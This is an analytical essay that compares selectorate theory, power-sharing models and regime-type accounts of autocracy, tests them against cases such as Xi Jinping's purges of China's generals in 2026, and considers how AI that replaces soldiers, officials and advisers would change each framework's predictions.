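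Geddes's central point holds even if everyone wants the same thing, as long as they have different alternatives. The usual preference for theories with fewer assumptions is therefore not a reason to reject it. Suppose a place in government is worth 10 to any insider if the regime survives a crisis and nothing if it falls, and insiders can leave beforehand. An officer whose career in barracks is worth 6 should leave when the regime's chance of survival drops below 60 percent. A party official whose prospects in opposition are worth 3 should stay until it drops below 30 percent, and clients who would go to prison if they left should stay however low it gets.

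This reasoning is also incomplete. It implies that personalist regimes should be the hardest to bring down, but party regimes last longer. Geddes argues that personalist regimes fall sooner because they benefit a narrower group, which leaves more people with a reason to attack them, and because they depend on one person's survival. Magaloni's account of credible promises offers another, compatible explanation.

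Magaloni's own survival analysis of autocracies between 1950 and 2000 confirms that party regimes outlast military ones. Regimes with a single legal party also outlast those in which a dominant party allows rivals to compete. This counts against the argument that multiparty elections strengthen insiders against the dictator, unless the elections also weaken the regime in other ways that outweigh this benefit.

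In *The Politics of Dictatorship*, Frantz and Ezrow (2011) instead criticise Magaloni's theory for treating dictators as if they could build their institutions from scratch. Most dictators come to power leading an army faction, a party or a movement that already has its own rules. The more organised that group is, the harder it is for the leader to reshape. Walter Ulbricht purged and expelled members of East Germany's ruling party to increase his power, but other members limited his success.

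### Mixed cases and circular labels

Many regimes do not fit one type. Geddes put Augusto Pinochet's Chile and Suharto's Indonesia in intermediate categories because the army kept some independence under a dominant ruler. Definitions also differ. Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland count as military every dictatorship whose leader has ever been an officer, so their dataset contains more than twice as many years of military rule as that of Geddes and colleagues. A finding that military regimes are fragile therefore depends on whether "military" means rule by a group of officers or by any dictator who has been an officer.

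A more basic complaint is that a label can restate the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If a purge of officers raises a regime's personalism score, the score cannot then explain the purge. It can at most help predict outcomes that researchers did not use to construct it.

The same problem affects party regimes. Meng and colleagues found that many ruling parties do not outlast their founder. Geddes tries to exclude such parties by asking whether the organisation ever restrains the leader and controls careers. But while a founder is alive and popular, it is hard to tell whether a party never opposes him by choice or because it cannot. An observer can label the party correctly by waiting to see whether it survives him, but by then it is too late to use the label for prediction.

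Economic growth is a fairer test, since it is not part of the index. From 1961 to 2010, growth averaged 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.3 percent in autocracies with stronger institutions and 1.4 percent in personalist ones. Blattman and colleagues then compared each country's growth before and after regime changes, allowing for shocks common to all countries and for the country's recent income. They repeated this with eight codings of autocracy and six measures of personalism. Autocracy did not reduce growth in every version, but where it did, the loss was concentrated in personalist regimes.

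This suggests that the distinction reflects a real difference between regimes, but it does not support the regime-type approach over selectorate theory, because the two overlap. Blattman and colleagues define personalist rule as the concentration of power in an individual or small elite, which is close to a small winning coalition. They also take one of their proposed mechanisms, underinvestment in public goods, from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

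### What a count of supporters leaves out

The best defence of the typology is that regimes with the same number of supporters can have very different politics. Geddes and colleagues say that a military regime and a personalist one might have the same formal institutions and ratio of W to S, but that the officers in the military regime can restrain their leader better.

Argentina's military regime and Idi Amin's regime in Uganda both depended on a small group of armed men. Argentina's commanders agreed on detailed rules for sharing power before their 1976 coup. In 1981 the junta removed its president, Roberto Viola, because he had opened talks with union leaders and brought civilians into the cabinet. Amin's officers had no similar body through which to remove him, and he ruled until a Tanzanian invasion drove him out in 1979.

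Frantz and Ezrow trace such differences to whether insiders belong to an organisation that unites them and whether they control troops. Officers in a junta have both. Party leaders have the organisation but usually not the troops. A personal ruler's clients often have neither and compete for his favour. Leaders should therefore be easiest to unseat in military regimes and hardest to unseat in personalist ones. In the 2014 data, insiders and others removed the leader of a military regime in 16 to 20 percent of years, the highest rate of any regime type.

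How supporters are organised can matter a great deal even when W is the same. Suppose two rulers each depend on five people (W = 5), any three of whom could remove him. In the first regime, the five meet regularly as a junta, so three who are dissatisfied can discover this and act. In the second, they are rival clients, and a plotter has to approach two others privately. If each has an even chance of reporting the conversation, the plot has only a one-in-four chance of reaching an attempt.

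Frantz and Ezrow add that selectorate theory is hard to apply because in most dictatorships nobody can say who belongs to the selectorate. Ordinary soldiers, for instance, keep a military regime in power but rarely have any say in who leads it.

These points count against a simple headcount more than against the power-sharing models. A junta resembles the court in Myerson's model, where a ruler's supporters can communicate with one another, and a personal clique resembles the model's absolute ruler, who deals with each supporter separately. The typology explains these mechanisms less precisely than the models do, but observers can see whether a junta meets far more easily than they can measure a coup's chance of success.

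### Succession and the crown-prince problem

Every autocracy eventually has to replace its leader, and the types differ most in how they handle this. When an assassin killed Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, in 1981, Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same ruling group and the regime continued. Dictatorships survive the loss of a dictator about half the time, according to Geddes and colleagues, but personalist regimes usually end when the ruler goes.

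Of the 51 personalist regimes in Geddes's 1999 data, only four lasted more than a short time after the founder's death or removal: António Salazar's in Portugal, Anastasio Somoza's in Nicaragua, William Tubman's in Liberia and François Duvalier's in Haiti. Eight of the 51 were still in power in 1998, so four out of 43 is the fairer count. The political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen gave Science Norway a looser estimate, putting the chance of collapse at more than 50 percent. Both figures combine natural deaths with removals, and many removals are attacks on the whole regime. A ruler who dies naturally leaves behind allies who want to keep their posts, so his regime should be more likely to survive than these figures suggest.

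A personal ruler's success makes succession harder, because he has protected himself by spending years getting rid of able and ambitious subordinates, the people most likely to hold the regime together after him. Salazar's successor, Marcello Caetano, lasted six years, and Geddes cites a historian's description of him as a cautious and indecisive follower who had stood too long in his mentor's shadow.

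Naming an heir may discourage plots by making ministers more confident of keeping their posts. For example, a minister might earn 1 a year and value each year's income at 0.9 times the previous year's, under a ruler with a 10 percent chance of dying each year. If the minister has an even chance of keeping the post permanently under an unknown successor, the post is worth 7.6 today. If the ruler names an heir who is 90 percent likely to keep the minister on, it is worth 9.5. The minister then has about a quarter more to lose by plotting, with no increase in pay.

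But an heir also gives discontented insiders an obvious person to rally around. He gains from the ruler's death, and others can easily believe that he could govern. Political scientists call this the crown-prince problem. In 1995 Qatar's crown prince, Hamad bin Khalifa Al Thani, deposed his father, the emir, who was abroad. In China, the Communist Party's 1969 constitution named Lin Biao as Mao Zedong's successor. Two years later Lin died in a plane crash while fleeing the country, and the party accused him of plotting a coup.

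An heir has to compare the value of seizing power with the value of waiting. Let the ruler's office be worth 100 to whoever obtains it, and let a coup by the heir succeed 40 percent of the time and otherwise leave him with nothing. The coup is then worth 40. If the heir discounts the future as the minister does, and ignoring his income in the meantime, waiting is worth:

| Ruler's yearly chance of dying | Yearly chance that the heir loses his place | Value of waiting | What the heir does |
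|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 15 | Attempts a coup |
| 10% | 0% | 47 | Waits |
| 10% | 10% | 32 | Attempts a coup |
| 30% | 10% | 59 | Waits |

Naming an heir is therefore much riskier for a healthy, middle-aged ruler than for a dying one. But allies want reassurance well before the ruler is visibly dying. By that point, they may already have started looking for a new patron.

The heir's confidence in the ruler matters just as much. If the ruler has a 10 percent chance of dying each year, the heir should try to overthrow him when he thinks his own yearly chance of losing his place is above about 4 percent. An heir can lose his place because the ruler changes his mind or because the heir dies first. The risk of dying first is one reason to choose a son, who can expect to outlive his father, over a deputy of the ruler's own age. In Nicaragua and Haiti, the dictators' sons succeeded them and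 kept the regimes going.

A party or a royal family can reduce the danger by setting the succession procedure in advance. Mexico's presidents left after six years, so a chosen successor knew how long he had to wait, and officials could rely on the party to protect their careers whoever became president. Military regimes also replace leaders without falling, though often by coup. In the 2014 data, they lost leaders in 16 to 20 percent of years but collapsed in about 13 percent.

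A ruler with no living rivals left can't easily use the same solution. Nobody can force him to keep his word to an heir, so the heir has to worry about being replaced, and the ruler has to worry about what the heir will do to prevent it. If he names no heir, his allies must each prepare for his death, knowing that the others are doing the same. He also can't guarantee his allies anything after he dies, because he won't be there to pay them or to punish anyone who pushes them aside.

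## How well each framework has explained past autocracies

Changes inside autocracies are harder to explain than differences between autocracies and democracies. Almost any measure of political openness correlates with literacy and life expectancy, so a theory can match those differences between regimes without explaining much about dictators. The harder questions include why one ruler tightens control while another loosens it, and why some rulers lose office after a purge and others do not. Researchers have tested the three frameworks on different outcomes of this kind, so no single score can rank them.

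### Coalition size or democracy?

Much of the original evidence for selectorate theory compared democracies with dictatorships. In *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors reported that countries with larger winning coalitions did better on many measures, from literacy to economic growth, after controlling for democracy. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) showed that their method did not properly control for democracy.

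*The Logic of Political Survival* measures coalition size with a variable, W, that draws on standard democracy scores and has a correlation of about 0.8 with democracy. The book's regressions control only for the part of democracy that W does not explain, so they attribute to W any effect that W and democracy share. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy itself, 28 of 70 results lost statistical significance and another 5 became significant in the opposite direction.

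Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted this criticism in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008) and ran new tests. W was related in the expected direction to 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. These tests control for the elements of democracy that are not part of W, so the result depends on which elements are counted as part of it. Neither these results nor the earlier ones reveal much about differences among dictatorships.

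Gallagher and Hanson (2013) argue in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* that the theory expects every communist state to resemble North Korea, where a narrow elite rules harshly and does little for general welfare. China and Vietnam instead combined repression with fast growth and large reductions in poverty. The 2008 selectorate model rules this out because it assumes that a ruler who provides more schools and clinics must also allow more free speech and assembly, and vice versa.

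A selectorate theorist could separate these two kinds of public goods and keep the rest of the theory. It is harder to accommodate another of Gallagher and Hanson's objections, that the model assumes all members of the selectorate want the same things. A small coalition of exporters might want good ports and educated workers, while a small coalition of landowners might not. Who is in the coalition would then matter at least as much as its size.

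Their later article, *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), also questions whether the concepts of selectorate and winning coalition are useful in countries where no formal rules govern the succession, or where nobody follows them. Suppose a constitution lets parliament choose the president, but in practice a few generals decide. An observer who wants to measure the winning coalition must first find out which generals matter, and that is much of what the theory was supposed to explain.

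### Predicting which way institutions move

In their 2022 test, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith infer W from experts' ratings of a country's institutions instead of counting supporters. The ratings cover four things: how independent the election authority is, how independent opposition parties are, what barriers parties face, and whether a family, an army or a single party controls the succession. They average the four ratings and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

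The first stage of the analysis estimates each country's risk of a revolution, a coup and a change of leader in each year, using recent protests, income, growth, population and W, along with the leader's age, health and time in office. The second stage uses these risks to predict how W changes over three years. The results support the theory if W grows when the risk of revolution is high, shrinks when the risk of a coup is high, and changes more in either direction when the leader is more likely to lose office. The data cover more than 7,000 country-years in 162 countries, including democracies, and the analysis compares each country with itself at other times.

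All three predictions held. In the simplest version, a 10-percentage-point rise in the risk of a coup lowers W, the measure of winning coalition size, by 0.039, and the same rise in the risk of revolution increases it by 0.014.

These shifts are modest, especially since coups are rare and a 10-point rise in coup risk is large. When W is 0.4, the changes the model cannot explain have a standard deviation of about 0.09. If nothing else were pushing W up or down, a prediction that the coalition would narrow after such a rise would be right about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance.

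A more flexible version lets the effects vary with the size of the coalition. Its coefficients imply the following:

| Coalition size (W) at the start | Change in W after a 10-point rise in coup risk | Change in W after a 10-point rise in revolution risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.001 | +0.011 |
| 0.2 | −0.020 | +0.012 |
| 0.4 | −0.041 | +0.010 |
| 0.8 | −0.007 | −0.005 |

Coup risk has the largest effect in regimes between closed dictatorship and full democracy, where selectorate theory predicts that coalition members are most open to change. It has almost no effect in the most closed dictatorships, perhaps because their institutions can hardly become narrower. The test therefore supports the theory mainly for the intermediate regimes.

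Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also argue that the risk of a coup or revolution shapes institutions more than the event does. The evidence is mixed. In the simplest version, actual coups, revolutions and leadership changes fit the changes in W slightly better than the estimated risks do. The risks fit better only in the more flexible version.

The first stage predicts coups and revolutions poorly, explaining less than a tenth of the variation within countries. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expected this because leaders try to prevent the coups they see coming. Their explanation is reasonable, but a model that omitted the true causes of coups would also predict them poorly, so the poor fit is not evidence for the theory.

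The test shows that past institutions moved in the direction the theory expects, but not that an observer could have predicted those changes. It counts a leader as sick if he died of a chronic disease within the next five years, which nobody could have known for certain at the time. It also estimates the risks from the same years in which it looks for changes.

High risk was associated with unstable institutions among leaders who survived but not among those who fell, a difference that is hard to interpret. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suggest that leaders who fail to change institutions in time lose office. But leaders who fell within a year or two had little time to change anything, and for those cases the three-year change in W also includes any changes their successors made.

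### Legislatures, coups and recessions

The balance of power between a ruler and his allies is as hard to observe as the number of supporters he needs. Boix and Svolik therefore use two proxies for a ruler's ability to manage with few allies: an economy that exports a single product, whose revenue he can easily seize, and the Cold War, when many dictators could rely on a superpower. They expect fewer legislatures in both situations, because weak allies cannot make a ruler keep a power-sharing deal.

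A dictator with a highly diversified economy had about a one-in-eight chance each year of creating a legislature, compared with one in 28 for a dictator whose country exported only one product. When the Cold War ended, the yearly chance in single-export economies rose from 3.6 to 6.9 percent. But oil exports, perhaps the most obvious source of income that requires few allies, had no clear association with legislatures. The end of the Cold War is also an imperfect measure of changes in Western support for dictators, because Western powers may have changed what they wanted from them too.

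Boix and Svolik then compare how dictators with and without a legislature lost office between 1945 and 2001:

| | With a legislature | Without a legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Left through a coup | 20% | 58% |
| Left through a revolt | 3% | 8% |
| Left through an election or term limit | 15% | 1% |
| Left through natural causes | 14% | 7% |
| Average time in office | 8.5 years | 6.1 years |

After controlling for income, growth and other factors, they estimate that a legislature cuts the risk of a coup about eightfold. Average time in office differs much less between leaders with and without legislatures, partly because those with legislatures more often leave in other ways, such as elections. Legislatures had no clear effect on a leader's risk of dying naturally, which is reassuring because such an effect would have suggested that legislatures were just a sign of some other difference between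 countries.

The power-sharing model also implies that a legislature protects a ruler during a recession, when allies might otherwise suspect him of hiding money. The estimates point in that direction but are of borderline statistical significance.

The eightfold figure probably exaggerates the protection that legislatures give. Dictators who came to power in a coup tended to close existing legislatures, so countries with many coups often had no legislature. If the same problems cause one coup after another, a legislature will appear to prevent coups that were unlikely anyway.

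The model's most distinctive implication, that a legislature helps only while the allies could still remove the ruler, also remains largely untested. Boix and Svolik test whether legislatures are rarer when rulers are strong, but not whether a legislature stops making a difference once a ruler is too strong to remove. This would be hard to test, because a ruler that strong has little to fear from a coup with or without a legislature.

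### Everyday dismissals and reshuffles

Rulers spend far more time moving officials around than surviving coups. In *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, Baturo and Olar (2026) studied the cabinets of 402 autocratic leaders between 1967 and 2020. They counted ministers who left the cabinet for good as dismissed, and those who changed posts or returned after an absence as reshuffled. The median ruler dismissed about one in seven top officials a year and reshuffled about as many.

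A leader's yearly chance of losing office rose with the rate at which they dismissed ministers, from 6.5 percent at the lowest rate to 23.5 percent at the highest. It fell with the rate of reshuffling, from 12 percent at the lowest rate to 4 percent at the highest.

Baturo and Olar argue that a reshuffle separates an official from his local followers but leaves him with a stake in the regime, while a dismissal warns everyone else that they could be next. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had eight chiefs of his security police, the KGB, between 1994 and 2020. Seven moved to other posts and one retired. When mass protests broke out in 2020, Lukashenko reassigned rather than fired the officials who had failed to prevent them, and almost none of the elite deserted him.

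In Angola, President Agostinho Neto dismissed his interior minister, Nito Alves, in 1976 but left him in the party's top ranks for months. During that time Alves organised other discontented officials and attempted a coup, which failed only because Cuban troops intervened. Across the full sample, more dismissals were associated with more coup attempts, while reshuffles had no clear effect.

These results count against the simplest reading of the loyalty norm, that replaceable supporters are loyal. They fit the later model by Melnick and co-authors better, because it includes supporters' fear of their own ruler, and they also fit the power-sharing view that allies watch for signs of a broken deal. But neither basic model includes an official who loses his power base and keeps his income, which seems to be one of the most useful arrangements available to a dictator.

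Baturo and Olar think theories centred on violent conflict overlook how routine and cooperative relations between leaders and their officials often are. Their evidence mostly corrects these theories rather than refuting them, since dismissals are dangerous largely because dismissed officials and their friends may rebel. Dismissals also did not increase a leader's risk after a failed coup, when the leader could better tell who was disloyal.

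The main doubt is about cause and effect, because a ruler already in trouble may dismiss more people. Baturo and Olar control for protests, failed coups, economic growth and regime type, but acknowledge that these controls cannot prove causation. Their cabinet data also count deaths, retirements and moves to lesser posts outside the cabinet as dismissals.

### Why economic opening can bring repression

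According to Kaire, about half of all autocracies, including Mexico, Malaysia and Senegal, became more repressive after opening their economies. Forty years ago, many economists expected free markets to weaken dictators, because people who did not depend on the state for jobs and credit could oppose it without losing either.

The prediction for Cuba rests on Kaire's explanation that a ruler cracks down on outsiders to reassure strong insiders. The insiders need reassurance because economic opening can enrich business owners and strengthen opposition leaders, who may later force their way into the ruling group. Mexico's presidents, for example, compensated the party elite for accepting economic opening by repressing an opposition they had long tolerated. A ruler with weak insiders does not have to make this concession.

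Repression might rise in half of autocracies for many reasons, so that figure alone is weak evidence. The argument depends on whether the increase came mainly where insiders were strong. If it did, Kaire's work supports the power-sharing approach on a question that Boix and Svolik did not consider.

Selectorate theory can explain part of the pattern, because members of a small coalition also object to newcomers who would reduce their share. But under that theory, the cause would be the coalition's size. Kaire, by contrast, expects two regimes with equally small coalitions to respond differently to the same reform if the insiders are strong in one and weak in the other.

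### The removals in China's military leadership

China is a harder test because an observer can ask what each framework implied before the outcome was known. Xi Jinping had already purged senior officers in his first five years in power. According to CSIS's *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, the officers included two former vice chairmen and two sitting members of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces.

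The second wave went much further. CSIS, a Washington think tank, identified 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or reached that rank later, and listed 41 of them as purged or potentially purged by 20 February 2026.

In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its joint staff. Their formal removal in August left two active members, one of them Xi, on a body that once had seven, as AsiaOne reported in *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). In September the party leadership expelled both men for disloyalty, bribery and forming "self-serving cliques," according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). At the end of October, the party promoted the commission's one remaining general, Zhang Shengmin, to the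 Politburo, as Wu reported in *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026).

Selectorate theory implied in 2022 that Xi would prefer to depend on fewer people, but it attributes this preference to every ruler, so it gave no particular reason to expect a purge in China, or at that time. Melnick and co-authors' model of gradual learning implies that dismissals become rarer as a ruler finds out whom he can trust, but Xi's larger purge came after a decade in power. The model could still explain the dismissal of those among the 47 who had only recently become generals. It less easily explains that of Zhang Youxia, who was a close ally of Xi, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026).

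Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2022 measure would barely have changed after the purge, because it depends on election authorities, parties and the rules of succession, none of which change when generals are removed. It is also unclear whether W has fallen, because Xi has been filling many of the vacancies. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that by August new full generals had taken over key commands, while acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other posts. If Xi still needs as many officers as before, the purge has changed the coalition's members but not its size.

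In 2022, a power-sharing theorist could have predicted Xi's purge of his generals only with a good estimate of how strong they were. The framework allows for a purge whether or not anyone could still remove him. If nobody could, he was free to dismiss some generals without fearing the rest, and if some generals could, he had a reason to dismiss them before they removed him.

Analysts still disagree about that. An article published by Marine Corps University describes Zhang Youxia as "exceptionally powerful", which suggests that Xi was removing a potential rival. Saunders, in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, notes that many analyses assume a tacit bargain between party and army, and examines how much autonomy Xi allows the army in military matters. If there was such a bargain and Xi broke it, the lack of visible resistance suggests that the officers were too weak or too poorly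 informed to enforce it, though an observer can conclude this only afterwards.

Zhang Shengmin, the one general left on the commission, fits this account. M. Taylor Fravel points out in CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* that Zhang is a political commissar who has worked on discipline and personnel, not on operations or training. That background probably makes him less able than a former field commander to turn troops against Xi.

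The regime-type approach leads to two different predictions. China's label as a party regime would have been misleading, because Geddes expects established parties to co-opt critics instead of expelling them. The personalism index would have done better. Xi had already purged officers in his first term, so an observer in 2022 could reasonably have expected more purges. Because this prediction relies on earlier purges, it avoids the circularity of explaining a purge by a score that the same purge raised. But it only extends an existing pattern, and would not have shown that the second wave would reach most of the top generals.

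Public evidence is not enough to tell why Xi removed the generals. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, finds accusations of faction-building in official statements, which would fit a ruler breaking up a rival network. CSIS stresses that Xi sees corruption as an obstacle to modernising the armed forces, and if generals were selling promotions, a genuine anti-corruption campaign would have removed many of the same people. The party would probably have accused them of disloyalty either way. Outsiders know so little about the army's leadership that they identified its new regional commanders from the insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing, according to The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026).

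Baturo and Olar's results suggest that removals on this scale should put Xi in more danger, and RSIS expects them to spread mistrust and anxiety among officials. Xi's survival so far is weak evidence against this, because even a leader with a 23.5 percent chance of losing office each year, Baturo and Olar's highest estimate, would survive four years about one time in three.

Later appointments to the commission may be more informative. If Xi leaves most seats empty for years and the army still obeys him, he probably needs fewer generals, which would mean a smaller W. If he fills all the seats with officers who have no followers, W may be the same while the balance of power has moved towards him.

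The table summarises each framework's record on changes inside autocracies, including the regime-type findings on survival.

| Framework | Predicted well | Predicted badly | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectorate theory | Whether institutions widen or narrow in mid-range regimes, given the risks of revolution and coup | Growth under repression in China and Vietnam; the danger of frequent dismissals | Which people belong to the coalition; purges that leave formal institutions unchanged |
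| Power-sharing models | Fewer coups against rulers with legislatures; fewer legislatures in single-export economies | The expected link between oil and legislatures, which did not appear | Routine reshuffles; how to measure the balance of power before a purge |
| Regime types | How long regimes last and how they end; further purges by rulers who already score high on personalism | The scale of the Chinese purge, given China's label as a party regime | When a ruler will start to concentrate power, and why insiders let it happen |

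## What each framework predicts when AI replaces supporters

The three frameworks were designed to explain human supporters, so applying them to AI requires first deciding which of their variables AI would change. Predictions here that are not attributed to a named work are inferences from the models, and the models' developers might not accept them all.

The two frameworks largely agree that a ruler with AI that obeys him will need fewer human supporters, but they predict different outcomes for the supporters he still needs.

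### Machines replace soldiers and police

Suppose armed drones replace 45 of the 50 people whose support a ruler needs. In selectorate theory, this shrinks W, the size of the winning coalition, from 50 to 5. In the earlier worked example, each remaining supporter's pay then rises almost tenfold, while the ruler's total bill barely changes. If the drones instead replace only conscripts who had no say in who rules, the theory predicts no change within the ruling group.

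In Boix and Svolik's model, replacing supporters with AI changes λ, the ruler's own share of power. Replacing conscripts counts even if they never had a political voice, because a ruler who no longer needs them to hold the capital has gained power. If machines that obey only the ruler raise λ from 0.1 to 0.3, the share of his allies who must join a rebellion for it to succeed rises from 40 percent to two thirds.

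The regime-type approach focuses on what officers could do after leaving government. In the earlier example, an officer whose career in barracks was worth 6 gave up power when the regime's chance of survival fell below 60 percent. If machines shrink the army until that career is worth only 3, the officer should hold on until the chance falls below 30 percent, as a party official would. Military regimes have been the quickest to negotiate their way out of power, and automation could make them slower to do so.

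### Machines watch insiders

Using a program to read a minister's messages does not remove the minister from the winning coalition, so surveillance need not change the coalition's size, W. It does change what the ruler knows and the chance that a rebellion succeeds.

The original selectorate model is of little help here, because it treats a supporter's place under the present ruler as certain. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger 2024) compares that case with the opposite extreme, in which supporters are as unsure of their place under the ruler as under a challenger. The ruler then loses his whole advantage and has to match the challenger's best offer. In the worked example, a coalition of 50 would cost him all 1,000 instead of 105.

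Real regimes fall between the two. Zeilberger notes that Hu Jintao left the Chinese Communist Party largely intact during his decade in power. In the 1970s, factions within the Derg, Ethiopia's ruling council, jailed and killed one another until nearly all its chief founders were victims.

The accuracy of surveillance determines whether it moves a regime towards Hu's China or towards the Derg. If it reliably clears loyal ministers, they can feel safer and will accept less pay. If it often accuses them wrongly, they have less reason to prefer the present ruler to the next one and will demand more pay.

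In the power-sharing models, the same ministers may be unable to get that money, because a ruler who is harder to overthrow has less reason to pay them. Inaccurate surveillance could therefore lead insiders to want more money while weakening their ability to get it.

Surveillance should make the most difference in juntas and established parties, where insiders protect themselves by talking to one another. It should matter less under a personal ruler, whose clients already expect their rivals to report them. If officers in a junta stop speaking freely, they will be nearly as isolated as those clients, even though each still commands troops.

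### Machines replace officials and workers

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traced how six countries built and used AI systems for official work, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. It found that users often neglect the checks meant to keep humans in charge, so officials can keep their jobs after software has in effect taken over their decisions. A count of officials would not show this change, even though it could remove the restraining influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* attributes to officials' judgement.

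In the wider economy, AI already contributes to skilled work such as chip design and drug development. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) expects large-scale automation to follow, but relies on forecasts and does not measure how much work AI does now. The paper also calls human talent a key bottleneck in AI development, but the studies it cites, from 2020 and 2023, are too old to show whether it still is.

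Von Knebel argues that many rulers extended the vote because they needed people as soldiers, taxpayers and educated workers. For example, European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. A ruler whose machines fight and work no longer has these reasons to share power. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, similarly argues that a state that taxes AI capital instead of wages loses its incentive to look after citizens, as states that live off oil already have.

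Oil states are an uncertain guide, however. *Position* describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where many citizens hold well-paid public jobs. Von Knebel draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Gulf, suggesting that rulers might keep providing basic services and that such autocracies could be the most stable of all. *Algorithmic A-Legality* predicts that automation will make authoritarian states less secure by making more and more citizens redundant and disaffected.

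Selectorate theory helps explain why both outcomes are possible. Replacing workers who never had a say leaves W unchanged but changes where the ruler's revenue comes from. In the 2008 model by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, income that does not depend on people's work, such as oil revenue, makes a ruler more likely to suppress freedoms when revolution threatens, but also gives the public more to gain from revolution. Income from machines should have the same effects. Gulf rulers reduce that gain by sharing money with the public without granting freedoms, a combination the model leaves out.

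More revenue does not by itself change anyone's loyalty. If AI doubled R from 1,000 to 2,000 in the worked example, a challenger could offer twice as much, so the ruler would have to double everyone's pay, and he would also keep twice as much.

In the power-sharing models, outsiders can punish a ruler by revolting or by withholding something he needs. Automation weakens the second punishment, because a strike does him little harm if machines can replace the workers. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on technology and political power, suggests that mass protests may become easy to ignore while individual hackers and saboteurs can still disrupt large systems. But saboteurs are harder to bargain with than unions. A union can end a strike in return for higher wages, whereas a hacker who makes a deal with the government cannot promise that other hackers will stop.

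Established party regimes are particularly vulnerable because they reward members with careers in the state. In the earlier example, a junior post with regular promotions was worth 6.7 to an official. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that software will take over the post, it is worth only 2.7. Even at the same salary, the official has much less to lose by joining a plot. So far the evidence points the other way. Up to 2023, ruling parties' local organisations grew stronger where AI surveillance spread. But surveillance gives local members something to do, which automating their own jobs would not.

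### Machines replace advisers

In the basic selectorate model, an adviser counts toward W, the size of the winning coalition, only if the ruler would fall without the adviser's support, so replacing most advisers with AI doesn't change W. It has a larger effect on what the ruler knows, because rivals in Egorov and Sonin's model can bribe advisers to hide a warning, which they couldn't do with a reliable machine.

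Better advice on choosing replacements makes it safer for a ruler to purge his most capable subordinates. In the earlier example based on the model by Shih, Zhang and Liu, half of the possible replacements were incompetent. When severe threats were common, a purge carried a 20 percent risk of collapse, so the dictator was safer keeping a lieutenant who had a 10 percent chance of staging a coup. Suppose AI helps the dictator choose well enough that only one replacement in ten is incompetent. The risk from a purge then falls to 4 percent, below the 10 percent risk of keeping the lieutenant, so the dictator is safer removing him.

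This result depends on the AI handling the crisis that actually arrives well. Von Knebel thinks the autocratic weakness AI is most likely to remove is poor information processing, of which the Soviet Union is the classic example. Anastasopoulos and Lian are less optimistic, because frightened people give such systems misleading signals. A ruler who has purged his best lieutenant may have nobody left to tell him that the AI is wrong.

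Personalist rulers have the most to gain from AI advice, because they have usually driven out the kind of able people party leaders still employ. They are also the least likely to have anyone who can check the advice.

### Do the remaining insiders earn more or less?

The frameworks' predictions differ most when a coalition shrinks from 50 people to five while the selectorate stays at 1,000. Selectorate theory predicts that each of the remaining five will earn 20 instead of 2.1 and stay loyal, because a defector would have only a one-in-200 chance of a lasting place in the next ruler's coalition.

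Power-sharing theorists would ask what the five can do if the 20 is never paid. In Boix and Svolik's model, a challenger must offer each ally more than 1.2 when the ruler's own power is 0.1, loyal allies earn 1 and the punishment for a failed rebellion is 2. If machines raise the ruler's power to 0.3, the challenger must offer more than 1.3 even if the ruler pays his allies nothing, so the ruler can stop paying them and still be slightly safer than before.

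The two predictions differ mainly because of one assumption. In the worked selectorate example, a supporter who defects always collects a share of the treasury. Suppose instead that a coup succeeds with probability p, and that a plotter who fails gets nothing. The ruler then has to pay each supporter

g = p × (R/W) × (1 − δ)/(1 − pδW/S).

With W at 5 and the other numbers as before, the results are:

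| Coup's chance of success after automation | Pay for each of the five | Compared with 2.1 before |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | Almost ten times as much |
| 50% | 10 | Almost five times as much |
| 20% | 4.0 | Almost twice as much |
| 10% | 2.0 | Slightly less |
| 0% | 0 | Nothing |

If AI shrinks the coalition to a tenth of its old size, each plotter can expect ten times as large a share of the treasury if a coup succeeds. The expected gain from a coup then stays the same only if its chance of success also falls to about a tenth of its old level. More generally, the remaining supporters gain if the coalition shrinks by a larger factor than the chance of a successful coup. Selectorate theory predicts their pay better in that case, and the power-sharing models predict it better if the chance of success falls by the larger factor.

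A smaller coalition can help plotters, because a plot that requires fewer conversations is easier to hide. A ruler who dismisses most of his insiders therefore needs machines that can stop a coup by the few who remain.

Other assumptions affect the selectorate result. As the earlier examples showed, the survivors gain nothing if plotters cannot count on looting the treasury on the day of the coup, and they gain even more if few other people can do their jobs. A 10 percent yearly risk of dismissal under any ruler also raises the pay each needs to stay loyal from 20 to 38.

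Zeilberger infers that because insecurity raises insiders' pay, they may permit purges, or even destabilise their own ranks, to extract more from the ruler. In the worked example, though, the extra pay only compensates for the extra risk, so a place in the coalition of five is worth about 201 in total with or without the risk of dismissal. An insider gains from the insecurity only if they know that the next purge will remove someone else.

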